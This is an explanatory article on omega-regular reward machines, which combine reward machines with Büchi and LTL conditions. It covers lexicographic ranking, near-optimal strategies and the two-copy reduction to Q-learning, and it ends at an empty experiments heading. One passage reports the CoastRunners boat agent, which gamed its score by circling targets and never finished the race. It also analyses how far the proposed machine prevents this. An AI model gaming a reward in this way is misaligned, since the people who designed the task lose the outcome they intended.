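# Omega-Regular Reward Machines: Joining Numerical Rewards with Requirements on Endless Behaviour

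## Two ways to tell a learning agent what to do

An omega-regular reward machine is a finite-state device that specifies a task for a learning agent. It outputs numerical rewards as the agent acts and sets a condition that the agent's behaviour must meet over an unending run. Ernst Moritz Hahn (University of Twente), Sven Schewe and Dominik Wojtczak (University of Liverpool), and Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi (University of Colorado Boulder) introduced it in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, published in the proceedings of the 2023 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). The paper combines reward machines, which come from reinforcement learning research, with omega-regular conditions, which come from formal verification, the part of computer science that checks whether a system behaves as its specification requires.

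### Rewards that depend on the past

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and, for every state and action, fixed probabilities of moving to each next state. Hahn and colleagues also label each state with the basic facts that hold there, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A strategy, often called a policy, is a rule that chooses the agent's next action. It may depend on the whole history and may choose at random. A *positional* strategy always takes the same action in the same state.

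To compare strategies one needs a single number for each, and the most common choice is discounted reward. Fix a discount factor λ, at least 0 and below 1, write ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on for the rewards on successive steps, and take the expected value of

ρ₁ + λρ₂ + λ²ρ₃ + λ³ρ₄ + …

The discount keeps the sum finite and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With λ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − λ) = 100, and a single reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.37.

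In the simplest set-up, the reward on a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward is *Markovian*, and it cannot express some very simple tasks. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on an office map, a grid 12 squares wide and 9 high. The agent sees its position and moves one square up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office.

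Suppose the agent starts at square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and then goes down twice to the office at (4, 4). This completes the task. If the agent skips the coffee and goes straight down, it does not complete the task, even though its last step, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), is the same. A Markovian reward must give that step one fixed number, so either both runs receive the 1 or neither does. A separate reward at the coffee machine does not help much, because the agent could collect it repeatedly by stepping on and off that square.

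Planning researchers have long faced this difficulty. In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) trace work on "non-Markovian rewards" back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. For a single errand, a programmer could add "has coffee" to the state by hand, and reward machines generalise this approach.

### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith proposed the reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They started from the observation that someone always has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent that can see the structure can learn faster. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, gave a cleaner definition,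 in which a reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of states, U;
- an initial state, u₀;
- a finite set of terminal states, F, separate from U, in which the task is over;
- a transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of events that have just occurred and gives the next machine state;
- a reward output, which gives for each machine state the reward function that applies while the machine is in it.

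In a *simple* reward machine, the output is a number determined by the machine state and the events. The events come from a labelling function, which maps each step in the environment to the set of propositions true at that step, such as "coffee", "office" or "mail". For a task that never ends, the designer leaves F, the set of terminal states, empty. The 2018 definition had no terminal states, so its reward machine for the coffee task instead used two dead-end states where the agent could earn no further reward.

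The coffee task needs two ordinary states, u₀ before the agent has coffee and u₁ after. The event "coffee" moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ with reward 0, and the event "office" moves it from u₁ to a terminal state with reward 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues also scatter decorations around the office. If the agent steps on one, the machine moves to a terminal state with reward 0. The machine runs as follows on the route above.

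| Move | Square reached | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | – |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | terminal | 1 |

The agent that goes straight down reaches the office while the machine is still in u₀. The event "office" leaves the machine in u₀, and the reward is 0.

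An ordinary learning algorithm still needs a Markovian reward, and the *product* supplies one. The product is a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state s and a machine state u. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the product moves to (s′, u′) with the probability that the environment moves from s to s′, where u′ is the one state that the machine's transition function gives for the events on that step. The reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. For example, the step down into the office earns 1 from ((4, 5), u₁) and 0 from ((4, 5), u₀), which are different states of the product.

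The state space grows from the 108 squares of the grid to 216 pairs, not counting terminal ones. But any standard method then applies, including Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state from experience without a model of the environment. A positional strategy on the product also translates back into a finite-memory strategy for the original environment, where the memory holds the current machine state.

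Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and that larger machines can distinguish histories whenever a finite set of regular expressions can. Because their memory is finite, reward machines cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a place when that count has no upper bound.

### Requirements on endless behaviour

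A reward machine without terminal states can reward a patrol that goes on for ever, but the agent still maximises a discounted sum, which may rank endless behaviours in an order the designer does not want. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same six authors, compares a strategy that is certain to succeed once every ten steps, for ever, with one that has an even chance of succeeding on every step or never succeeding. If the aim is for successes to keep coming, the first strategy is better. But with a reward of 1 for each success and a discount factor of λ = 0.99, the first is worth about 9.6 and the second is worth 50, so an agent maximising the discounted sum would choose the second.

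Büchi automata describe requirements of this other kind. A Büchi automaton has a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that may allow several next states for the same letter, and a set of accepting transitions. Its input is an infinite sequence of letters, and a run is a path through the automaton that follows this sequence letter by letter. The automaton accepts the sequence if some run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. When the automaton monitors an MDP, each letter is the set of propositions true at one step. A requirement is *omega-regular* if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that meet it.

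The smallest useful example has one state and two letters, a and b. Each letter has a loop from the state back to itself, and only the loop for a is accepting. On the sequence b, a, b, a, b, a, … the run takes the accepting loop at every second step forever, so the automaton accepts. On a sequence of a thousand a's followed by b forever, the run takes the accepting loop a thousand times and then never again, so the automaton rejects. No finite opening stretch of a sequence determines whether this automaton accepts it.

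Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to the verification of programs in 1977, is a more readable way to write requirements than automata. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The one-state automaton above corresponds to GF a, which means that at every point in the sequence, a is happening now or still lies ahead, so a occurs infinitely often. Reversing the operators gives FG a, which means that from some point on, a holds at every step. Hahn and colleagues give (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) as a typical requirement. The agent must eventually stay in the goal region for good and must never enter the trap.

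Vardi and Wolper showed in 1986 that every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton. Some Büchi automata, however, have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, the property "a holds at every second step, whatever happens in between" is omega-regular, but no LTL formula expresses it.

The coffee errand can also be expressed in this language, as the requirement that a robot deliver coffee again and again, without end. An automaton for this requirement has two states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and the event "office" leads from "has coffee" back to "no coffee yet" by an accepting transition. The automaton looks almost the same as the reward machine, with an accepting mark where the reward machine has the number 1. This resemblance makes it natural to put numbers and marks on the same transitions, as the combined machine does.

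Much as before, each state of the product pairs an environment state with an automaton state, and a step in the product is accepting when its automaton part is accepting. A strategy's satisfaction probability is the probability that it produces a run with infinitely many accepting steps. The automaton may now have several next states for the same letter, so the agent must choose one of them along with its action.

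This freedom is necessary because some omega-regular requirements, such as FG a, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton for FG a must allow the run to jump, at any point, into a part where only a may follow. An agent can often time this jump well by waiting until it can keep a true. With other automata, the agent has no good way to choose. For example, an automaton might require a guess at the start about how a later coin toss will land. It accepts every sequence because one of the two possible runs is always right, but an agent that guesses in advance succeeds only half the time.

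Automata that never put the agent at a disadvantage in this way, in any finite MDP, are called *good for MDPs*. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that every omega-regular requirement has such an automaton. According to Weinhuber and colleagues, the time needed to build one from an LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case.

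### How to give rewards, and what to give them for

Hahn and colleagues treat reward machines and formal specifications as two programming languages for rewards, the first imperative and the second declarative. With a reward machine, the designer writes down *how* to give rewards, specifying the numbers state by state. With LTL, the designer writes down *what* to give rewards for, and an automatic translation produces the numbers. Writing the numbers by hand lets designers use their expertise, for example by making one route through the office worth slightly more than another. An LTL formula is unambiguous, but it can only be satisfied or violated, so two robots that are both certain to deliver coffee forever rank equally, however slow one of them is.

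The paper rightly presents the contrast as only a rough one. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a designer can write a task in another language and have software turn it into a reward machine. A Büchi automaton drawn by hand is also just as step-by-step as a reward machine. The difference lies more in what the designer writes than in the device that runs beside the agent.

The 2023 paper also uses "quantitative" for objectives such as discounted reward and "qualitative" for logical requirements on infinite behaviour, but it warns that both words can mislead. For example, maximising the *probability* of meeting a logical requirement is a quantitative aim, and asking for any strategy whose reward exceeds a given budget is qualitative because the answer is yes or no. Kazemi and colleagues, including Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, still classify reward machines as "quantitative" and omega-regular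 specifications as "qualitative".

A year before the ECAI paper, Trivedi explained why he wanted such languages, when the US National Science Foundation gave him a five-year, $600,000 CAREER award for early-career researchers. The award also helped fund the paper. In CU Boulder's *Trivedi seeks to democratize artificial intelligence through CAREER award*, he compares reinforcement learning to training a dog, where a treat at the wrong moment can teach the animal to bark at its food. In software, according to the article, a badly designed reward might damage a power grid or lead to racially biased decisions about home loans. Trivedi proposed to free programmers from having to translate the outcomes they want into specific rewards, and to give them a formal system they can trust in place of gut feeling.

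## The combined machine and its ranking of goals

The main example in the 2023 paper is an office patrol in which discounted reward favours a risk that the designer would not want. Hahn and colleagues adapted it from the office map of Toro Icarte and colleagues. A robot must repeatedly visit the corner rooms A, B, C and D in that order, and it earns a reward of 1 for each round. In the new version, an electrical wire hangs from the ceiling between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by walking from A to B the long way, through D and C, and then retracing its steps. It can also try to mend the wire. The attempt permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5. Otherwise it clears the path, and from then on the robot can walk the four corners in a loop.

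Some illustrative numbers show why the robot takes the risk. Suppose a round takes 42 steps by the safe route and 30 steps after a repair, let λ = 0.99, and ignore the time the repair itself takes. The machine pays the 1 on the step after a round ends, so if every round takes L steps, the payments are worth

λ^L + λ^(2L) + λ^(3L) + … = λ^L/(1 − λ^L).

The safe route is worth about 1.90. The short loop is worth about 2.84, but the robot gets to walk it only four times in five, so the risky plan is worth 0.8 × 2.84, or about 2.27. An agent that maximises discounted reward will therefore try to mend the wire.

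Moving λ closer to 1 does not help. The value of a round of L steps then approaches 1/(L(1 − λ)), so the ratio of the risky plan to the safe one approaches 0.8 × 42/30 = 1.12, which is still above 1. At λ = 0.9999, for instance, the risky plan is worth about 266 and the safe one about 238. A smaller λ favours the risk even more, because the short loop brings the first payment sooner. With these lengths, then, no discount factor makes the safe route the better one. (If the safe round took fewer than 37.5 steps, a λ close enough to 1 would.)

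The designer could instead subtract a penalty when the robot breaks down. At λ = 0.99 the penalty would have to be worth more than about 1.85 at the start, and at λ = 0.9999 more than about 143. So a penalty can work, but the size needed depends on the route lengths, the chance of a breakdown and the discount factor, and the designer may not know the first two. Hahn and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between a high expected reward and a high probability of getting any reward. Their 2018 paper gave a smaller example, in which the risky action earns more as soon as its chance of success exceeds 1/2.

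The omega-regular version keeps the reward of 1 and also marks the transition that gives it as accepting. The robot must first maximize the probability of taking that transition infinitely often, and only then does reward count. The safe route does so with probability 1 and the risky plan with probability 0.8, so the safe route ranks higher regardless of their rewards.

A second example shows why the machine also needs rewards. The robot must bring mail and coffee to the office, again and again. It may collect them in either order, but mail first is better because the coffee has less time to get cold. A Büchi condition alone cannot express this preference. A condition that accepts both orders treats them as equal, while one that accepts only mail first turns the preference into a requirement, so a robot that can reach the mail only after the coffee fails completely. With the combined machine,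 the designer can accept deliveries in either order and add a reward of, say, 1 for picking up coffee when the robot already has the mail.

### The definition

An omega-regular reward machine is a tuple (Σ, U, u₀, δ, ρ, F). It combines a Büchi automaton, with alphabet Σ, states U, initial state u₀, transition relation δ and accepting transitions F, with a reward function ρ that assigns a number to each transition. Without F, the tuple is a reward machine that allows several possible next states. The patrol machine has five states.

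| Machine state | Leaves it on | Next state | Reward | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | room A | q₁ | 0 | no |
| q₁ | room B | q₂ | 0 | no |
| q₂ | room C | q₃ | 0 | no |
| q₃ | room D | q₄ | 0 | no |
| q₄ | any letter | q₀ | 1 | yes |

On any other letter, the machine stays where it is and pays nothing.

The product with an MDP works as before, except that its transitions now carry both a reward and, in some cases, an accepting mark. For a strategy σ and a product state q, let BSat_σ(q) be the satisfaction probability of σ from q, and let value_σ(q) be its discounted reward. BSat(q) is the highest satisfaction probability that any strategy reaches from q. The other quantity in the definition is

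Bval(q) = sup { value_σ(q) : BSat_σ(q) = BSat(q) },

where "sup" means the least upper bound. In words, Bval is the limit of what the agent can earn without giving up any chance of meeting the condition. This ranking is *lexicographic*. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

A strategy σ is *near-optimal*, for a given ε > 0, if BSat_σ(q₀) = BSat(q₀) and value_σ(q₀) > Bval(q₀) − ε, where q₀ is now the initial state of the product. Both versions of the paper misprint the inequality, swapping Bval and the strategy's value. As printed, it would hold for every strategy that reaches BSat, however little reward the strategy earned.

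The discounted reward is an average over all runs, including those that fail the condition. When BSat is below 1, a strategy can therefore improve its rank by earning more on the runs that fail.

### Choices inside the machine

When δ offers several next states, an action in the product is a pair (a, u′), where a is the move in the environment and u′ is the machine state the agent picks. Weinhuber and colleagues number the choices instead of naming the states. With this numbering, if δ offers at most k successors for each state and letter, the agent has at most k times as many actions as in the environment alone.

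Unlike the patrol machine, some machines are designed to give the agent a choice. In a *repair machine*, the agent may rewrite some observations before the automaton reads them, and each rewrite has a cost. Hahn and colleagues note that a repair machine and a Büchi automaton together form an omega-regular reward machine. The agent aims to meet the automaton's condition at the lowest discounted cost.

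When the automaton comes from an LTL formula, the agent's choices inside the machine can distort the ranking. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two probabilities. The *semantic* probability is the chance that the sequence of letters meets the requirement. The *syntactic* probability is the satisfaction probability in the product, which also depends on those choices. The syntactic probability is never higher, because only sequences that meet the requirement have accepting runs, but it can be lower, as with the automaton that requires a guess about a later coin toss.

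In their own, more extreme example, a run must predict every letter before it comes, and one wrong prediction makes the run fail. If a fair coin decides the letters, the agent gets n predictions right with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so it almost surely fails eventually. The semantic probability is 1, but the syntactic probability is 0. The lexicographic ranking puts BSat, a syntactic probability, before everything else, so with this automaton a strategy that cannot fail the real requirement could rank last, however much reward it earned.

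With a good-for-MDPs automaton the two optimal probabilities always agree, so BSat is the true optimal probability. Hahn and colleagues list deterministic automata among those that qualify, along with suitable "limit-deterministic" ones, which offer no further choices once a run has taken an accepting transition. Such an automaton can also be smaller than the general worst case. For requirements of the form "φ happens infinitely often", where finite behaviour is enough to establish φ, Weinhuber and colleagues give a construction whose size grows only singly exponentially with the size of the formula. The office patrol has this form, since a finite walk completes a round.

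The good-for-MDPs property concerns probabilities and does not guarantee anything about rewards. In a nondeterministic machine, two runs on the same letters can give different rewards, and the agent can choose the run that gives more. A designer can avoid this by pairing a good-for-MDPs automaton with a separate deterministic reward machine. The automaton then supplies the accepting marks, and the rewards depend only on what happened in the environment.

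### Why there may be no best strategy

Bval is a least upper bound, and sometimes no strategy attains it. Hahn and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the agent freely picks the next letter, a or b. Each a gives a reward of 1, each b gives 0, and the condition is that b occurs infinitely often.

The agent can meet the condition with certainty, so BSat = 1. If it picked a for ever it would earn 1/(1 − λ), the most that anyone could earn here, but it would fail the condition. Any strategy that meets the condition with probability 1 must, on almost every run, pick b at some finite step and lose the reward for that step. Its expected reward is therefore strictly below 1/(1 − λ). Yet the agent can come as close as it likes by picking a for k steps and b from then on, which earns

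(1 − λ^k)/(1 − λ).

So Bval = 1/(1 − λ), and no strategy reaches it, even with unlimited memory. With λ = 0.99, Bval is 100. To come within ε = 0.01 of it in this way, the agent needs 0.99^k < 0.0001, so k must be at least 917.

That strategy has to count to 917, but a randomised one needs no memory at all. If the agent picks b with probability p on every step, b occurs infinitely often with probability 1, and the expected reward is 100(1 − p). Any positive p below 1/10,000 is good enough for the same ε. (With average reward as the second goal, as Kazemi and colleagues show, an optimal strategy may exist but need infinite memory.)

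### Computing a near-optimal strategy

When the environment's transition probabilities are known, standard methods find Bval and a near-optimal strategy. Hahn and colleagues' procedure uses T(q, a)(q′) for the probability that action a leads from product state q to q′.

1. Find the states from which the agent can succeed with certainty. Delete every state from which no accepting transition is reachable, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, then every state with no actions left. Repeat until nothing changes. From the states that survive, the agent can meet the condition with probability 1.
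2. Find BSat for the deleted states. Give each surviving state the value p = 1. For the others, find the smallest non-negative numbers p_q such that p_q ≥ Σ T(q, a)(q′) p_q′ for every action a, where the sum runs over all next states q′. This is a linear program, and its solution is p_q = BSat(q).
3. Go back to the full product and delete every action whose sum is lower than p_q, since taking it would reduce the chance of success.
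4. Maximise reward with the actions that remain. A second linear program finds the smallest numbers v_q such that v_q ≥ Σ T(q, a)(q′)(ρ(q, a, q′) + λv_q′) for every remaining action. Then v_q = Bval(q), and the actions for which equality holds give a positional strategy τ.
5. Follow τ for k steps and then switch to a strategy σ* that meets the condition with the highest probability.

The switch is necessary because τ may delay success forever. In the example with the letters a and b, no action lowers the chance of success, so the procedure deletes nothing and τ picks a on every step. But τ uses only actions that preserve the best achievable chance of success, so switching to σ* at any time does not lower that chance. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.99, everything after step k can change the total by at most 200 × 0.99^k. Switching after 986 steps therefore reduces the total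 by less than 0.01 in any such machine. The paper also describes a version that switches with a small probability on each step.

In the patrol, the procedure deletes the attempt to mend the wire because its success probability is 0.8 in a state where 1 is possible. The second linear program then finds the shortest safe round. Here τ meets the condition without a switch, because the reward and the accepting mark are on the same transition and the robot cannot keep collecting reward without completing rounds.

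### Where the ranking gives odd results

In this ranking, no amount of reward can make up for even a slightly lower probability of meeting the condition. A strategy that meets it with probability 0.9001 and collects no reward ranks above one that meets it with probability 0.9 and collects a reward of a million. That may be right if failure means that somebody gets hurt, but it is hard to defend if the task is delivering coffee.

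Rewards also count only between exact ties, so the best strategy is sensitive to tiny changes in the environment. The robot would still take the long way round for ever if the chance that the repair disables it were one in a billion instead of one in five, but it would mend the wire if the chance were zero. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sensitivity in ordinary LTL. In its example, one of two actions always stays in the safe state, and the other leaves it with a small probability δ. An agent that does not know how small δ might be cannot fix in advance how many trials it needs to tell the actions apart.

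A small unavoidable risk can stop the condition from distinguishing between strategies. Suppose the patrol robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down for good on every step, whatever it does. Then every strategy has zero probability of patrolling for ever, so BSat is 0 and all strategies tie on the condition. The reward alone now ranks them, and the robot goes back to mending the wire. To restore the intended order, the designer would have to rewrite the condition, for example so that it also accepts runs that end in ordinary wear but not those that end at the wire.

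The ranking also permits long delays. Hahn and colleagues propose their machine as a remedy for a well-known failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for making progress. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race. Hahn and colleagues suggest keeping the rewards for targets and adding the condition that the boat eventually finishes.

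This rules out a boat that circles for ever, but not one that circles for a very long time. As long as the boat can still finish with certainty, all strategies that eventually finish satisfy the condition equally well, so they are ranked by their reward from the targets. This follows from the definition, not from an experiment. If circling earns a reward of 1 per step and nothing else earns any, the race has the same structure as the example with the letters a and b. At λ = 0.99, a boat would have to circle for at least 917 steps to come within ε = 0.01 of Bval, and each tenfold cut in ε would add about 229 more.

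The same holds for the *Ulysses contract*, another use the paper suggests, in which an agent binds its future self against temptation, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The rewards represent the temptations, and the condition represents the binding by requiring the agent to return to certain states infinitely often. This stops the agent from staying with a temptation forever, but it doesn't limit how long each stay can last.

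In Kazemi and colleagues' terms, "the boat eventually finishes" is a *liveness* requirement, because success remains possible after any finite number of steps. Adding a deadline makes it a *safety* requirement, where any failure can be detected after finitely many steps. If the boat had to finish within 500 steps, it would circle only until further delay began to lower its chance of finishing in time. The machine would also be larger, since it would need about 500 states to count the steps.

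The designer could also remove the reason to circle by rewarding each target only once, or by adding a large enough bonus for finishing. Suppose the boat circles for n steps at 1 per step and then finishes on the next step for a bonus R. At λ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 100 + 0.99ⁿ(R − 100). If R is above 100, the boat does best to finish at once, and if R is below 100, every further lap increases the total. The designer must then balance reward sizes again, as with the penalty for a breakdown, but a mistake now delays the finish rather than preventing it.

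Alur and colleagues build the preference for speed into the logic itself. In their discounted LTL, reaching a goal after n steps has the value λⁿ, so sooner is always better. If the agent first breaks a rule after n steps, the value is 1 − λⁿ, so a violation in the distant future barely lowers the value. They also discuss fixing a time horizon and using a logic for finite sequences. This makes the algorithms simpler, but the logic can express less. For example, "p infinitely often" and "p for ever from some point on" both come to mean that p holds at the last step.

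## Learning the combined goal from a single reward

The linear programs of the last section need the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Standard learning algorithms work without them, but they maximise a single sum of rewards, whereas the lexicographic ranking has two goals. Hahn and colleagues therefore turn the product into a new MDP that has only numerical rewards. A strategy that maximises expected total reward in this new MDP yields a near-optimal strategy for the original ranking, provided the designer chooses suitable values for two parameters, f and ζ.

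### Two copies of the product

The new MDP contains two copies of the product, copy 0 and copy 1, and one extra state t in which the run is over. The agent starts in copy 0, where each step goes as follows.

1. The agent takes an action a in product state q, and the environment and the machine move to q′ with their usual probabilities.
2. The agent receives the ordinary reward ρ(q, a, q′).
3. With probability λ the run stays in copy 0. With probability 1 − λ it continues from the same state q′ in copy 1, and it never comes back.

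In copy 1, the ordinary rewards stop. A transition without an accepting mark works as before but gives no reward. On an accepting transition, the run continues with probability ζ, and with probability 1 − ζ it jumps to t and the agent receives a reward of f. The designer chooses ζ between 0 and 1 and sets f to at least 1, usually to a large value.

Copy 0 has no discount factor, but the random exit has the same effect. The agent always collects the first reward. It collects the second only if the run stayed in copy 0 after the first step, which has probability λ, and the third only if the run stayed twice, which has probability λ². The exit does not depend on anything the agent does, so the expected plain sum of the rewards in copy 0 is

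E[ρ₁] + λE[ρ₂] + λ²E[ρ₃] + …,

which is the discounted reward. At λ = 0.99 the agent collects ordinary rewards for 100 steps on average.

The formal definition has a misprint in both versions of the paper. It gives 1 − λ as the probability of staying in copy 0 and λ as the probability of leaving. The figure that illustrates the construction and its caption have these the right way round. A programmer who followed the definition would get a discount factor of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.99, the second reward would then count a hundredth as much as the first, and rewards beyond the next step would have almost no effect on the agent's choices.

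This method does not require a model of the environment. The learning program lets the environment move, updates the machine state, and makes the random choices for λ and ζ itself.

### Detecting success that never ends

Copy 1 has to reward the agent for taking accepting transitions infinitely often, but no finite part of a run can show that the agent will do this. The solution comes from the 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues, published at the TACAS conference in 2019. In that paper, the agent starts in what is now copy 1, and its only aim is to reach t.

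A run that takes accepting transitions forever reaches t with probability 1, because every accepting transition gives it another chance to jump there. If a run takes only k accepting transitions, it fails the condition but still reaches t with probability 1 − ζ^k, an overestimate of at most k(1 − ζ). With ten accepting transitions, the overestimate is about 0.096 at ζ = 0.99 and about 0.010 at ζ = 0.999. As ζ approaches 1, the probability of reaching t therefore approaches the satisfaction probability, and once ζ is above some threshold, any strategy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the satisfaction probability.

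That threshold depends on the environment. Let δ be the difference between the two highest distinct satisfaction probabilities that positional strategies achieve, and let n be the largest expected number of accepting transitions that a positional strategy takes before the run settles into its final pattern. The proof requires (1 − ζ)n < δ. When some strategy meets the condition with certainty, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works, because only a strategy that meets it with certainty can reach t with probability 1.

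In practice, Q-learning can still fail to find the better choice when ζ is low. The 2018 paper tests this on a 41-state model in which the agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions along its length but leads to a part of the model with none, while the second has none along its length but leads to a part where they recur forever. The second is better for every ζ, but when ζ is low the first is almost as likely to reach t. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, the first chain would fail to reach t less than once in a million runs. After 20,000 training episodes at low ζ, Q-learning treated the two choices as equal and mixed them, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. At higher ζ it chose the second chain, and the probability jumped to 1.

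The agent also receives its reward late, only at the end of an episode. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, a 2020 paper by the same six authors, identifies this delay as a possible drawback of the reachability method. It proposes a scheme with more frequent rewards, but copy 1 of the 2023 construction uses the original reachability method.

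Both methods also need a way to restart the environment. Kazemi and colleagues tried the reachability method without restarts on their ten examples. They tested 200 parameter settings per example, training for ten million steps with each, and on many of the examples no setting succeeded. The two-copy version would presumably do no better, because an agent that never restarted would leave copy 0 after about 100 steps and learn nothing more about ordinary rewards.

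### Why the two parts add up to the ranking

Theorem 2 of the 2023 paper makes the link to the lexicographic ranking. For any ε between 0 and 1 there is a threshold f* such that, for every f ≥ f*, there is in turn a threshold ζ* below 1 such that, for every ζ between ζ* and 1, the best expected total reward from state q in copy 0 lies between

Bval(q) + f·BSat(q) and Bval(q) + f·BSat(q) + ε.

The lower limit comes from an agent that follows the reward-maximising strategy τ from the linear programs in copy 0 and the success-maximising strategy σ* in copy 1. Copy 0 contributes exactly Bval. Whenever the run moves to copy 1, the chance of success is on average still BSat, so copy 1 contributes at least f·BSat.

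A large f prevents the agent from giving up some chance of success for more ordinary reward, which might otherwise give it a higher total. An MDP with total rewards of this kind always has an optimal positional strategy, and there are only finitely many positional strategies. Those with a success probability below BSat therefore have a highest such probability, p*. Compared with a strategy that achieves BSat, each of them gains at most some fixed amount d in ordinary reward and loses at least an amount proportional to f·(BSat − p*). When f is large enough, the loss exceeds the gain for every such strategy.

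The remaining ε covers the undeserved credit in copy 1, and it explains why the designer must choose f before ζ. The credit is now worth up to f(1 − ζ)n. If n is 10 and ε is 0.01, ζ must be at least 0.9999 when f is 10, and at least 0.999999 when f is 1,000. A designer who fixed ζ first and then raised f would make the error larger, not smaller. (Where certain success is possible, the order matters less. For any fixed ζ, a large enough f still puts every strategy that risks failure behind.)

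The new MDP has a best strategy even when the original problem has none. In the example with the letters a and b, the agent picks a in copy 0 and b in copy 1 and earns the full 100 + f. Choosing b doesn't reduce its reward, because the ordinary rewards have already stopped.

In the original environment those rewards continue, so the learned strategy needs the same kind of switch as τ, from its copy-0 actions to its copy-1 actions after a fixed number of steps. If the agent instead switched at random with probability 1 − λ per step, as in training, the reward at step i would be multiplied by the usual discount factor λ^(i−1) and reduced again by the chance that the agent had already switched. In the example, the agent would earn 1/(1 − λ²), or about 50 instead of 100.

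By Theorem 3, Q-learning finds the best total reward and an optimal strategy once f and ζ are given, but the theorem does not provide a method for finding f and ζ.

### How large f has to be

The office patrol shows what determines f. With the route lengths used earlier, the plan to mend the wire gains 2.27 − 1.90 = 0.37 in ordinary reward, at a one-in-five risk of a breakdown. If the robot reaches the wire after m steps, the run is still in copy 0 with probability λ^m. If it has already moved to copy 1, no ordinary reward is left to tempt the robot. Planning to mend the wire therefore lowers the chance of collecting f by 0.2λ^m, and the safe route comes out ahead when

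f > 0.37/(0.2λ^m).

This is 1.94 when the wire is five steps from the start and 2.04 when it is ten steps away, so f has to be roughly 2.

The smaller the risk, the larger f must be. If the repair failed once in a thousand attempts, the risky plan would be worth about 2.84, a gain of 0.935. Then f would have to exceed 935 even with the wire right at the start. At one failure in a billion, f would have to exceed 900 million.

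With any fixed f, the agent maximises a weighted sum in which one percentage point of success probability is worth f/100 in ordinary reward, so it does not always follow the lexicographic ranking. At f = 10, the patrol robot would refuse the repair at a risk of 20 percent but attempt it at any risk below about 7 percent. The sum agrees with the ranking only when f is large enough that no available gain in ordinary reward outweighs the loss in success probability that comes with it.

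The designer also can't solve the problem by picking a very large f. At f = 1,000 and a risk of one in a thousand, the safe plan has a total value of about 1,001.90 and the risky one about 1,001.84. The safe plan correctly ranks higher, but the learner has to estimate both values from random samples accurately enough to detect a difference of 0.06.

The paper gives a general formula, f* ≥ d/(γ(BSat − p*)) + 1, but never defines γ. In its place there has to be a factor like λ^m, the chance that the run is still in copy 0 when the agent takes the fatal action. A bound that covers every case must assume that the agent takes this action as late as possible, after about as many steps as the product has states. The patrol in the experiments has 876 product states. With rewards of at most 1 per step, d could be as high as 100, and the formula would require an f of more than three million, although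 roughly 2 is enough.

At the start, the learner does not know the gain, the risk or the distance to the wire. Raising f until the learned strategy stops changing does not show that f is large enough, because a larger f might rule out a smaller risk. Alur and colleagues describe the same dependence on unknown properties of the environment in earlier methods that turn LTL into discounted rewards.

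The dependence is unavoidable for some kinds of reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no translation that doesn't use the transition probabilities can turn every goal of the form "eventually reach this place" or "never enter that one" into a reward machine with discounted rewards. For any discount factor, some environment has transition probabilities so small that a strategy certain to reach the goal takes too long to earn much. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that such a translation does exist for long-run average reward.

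### The experiments

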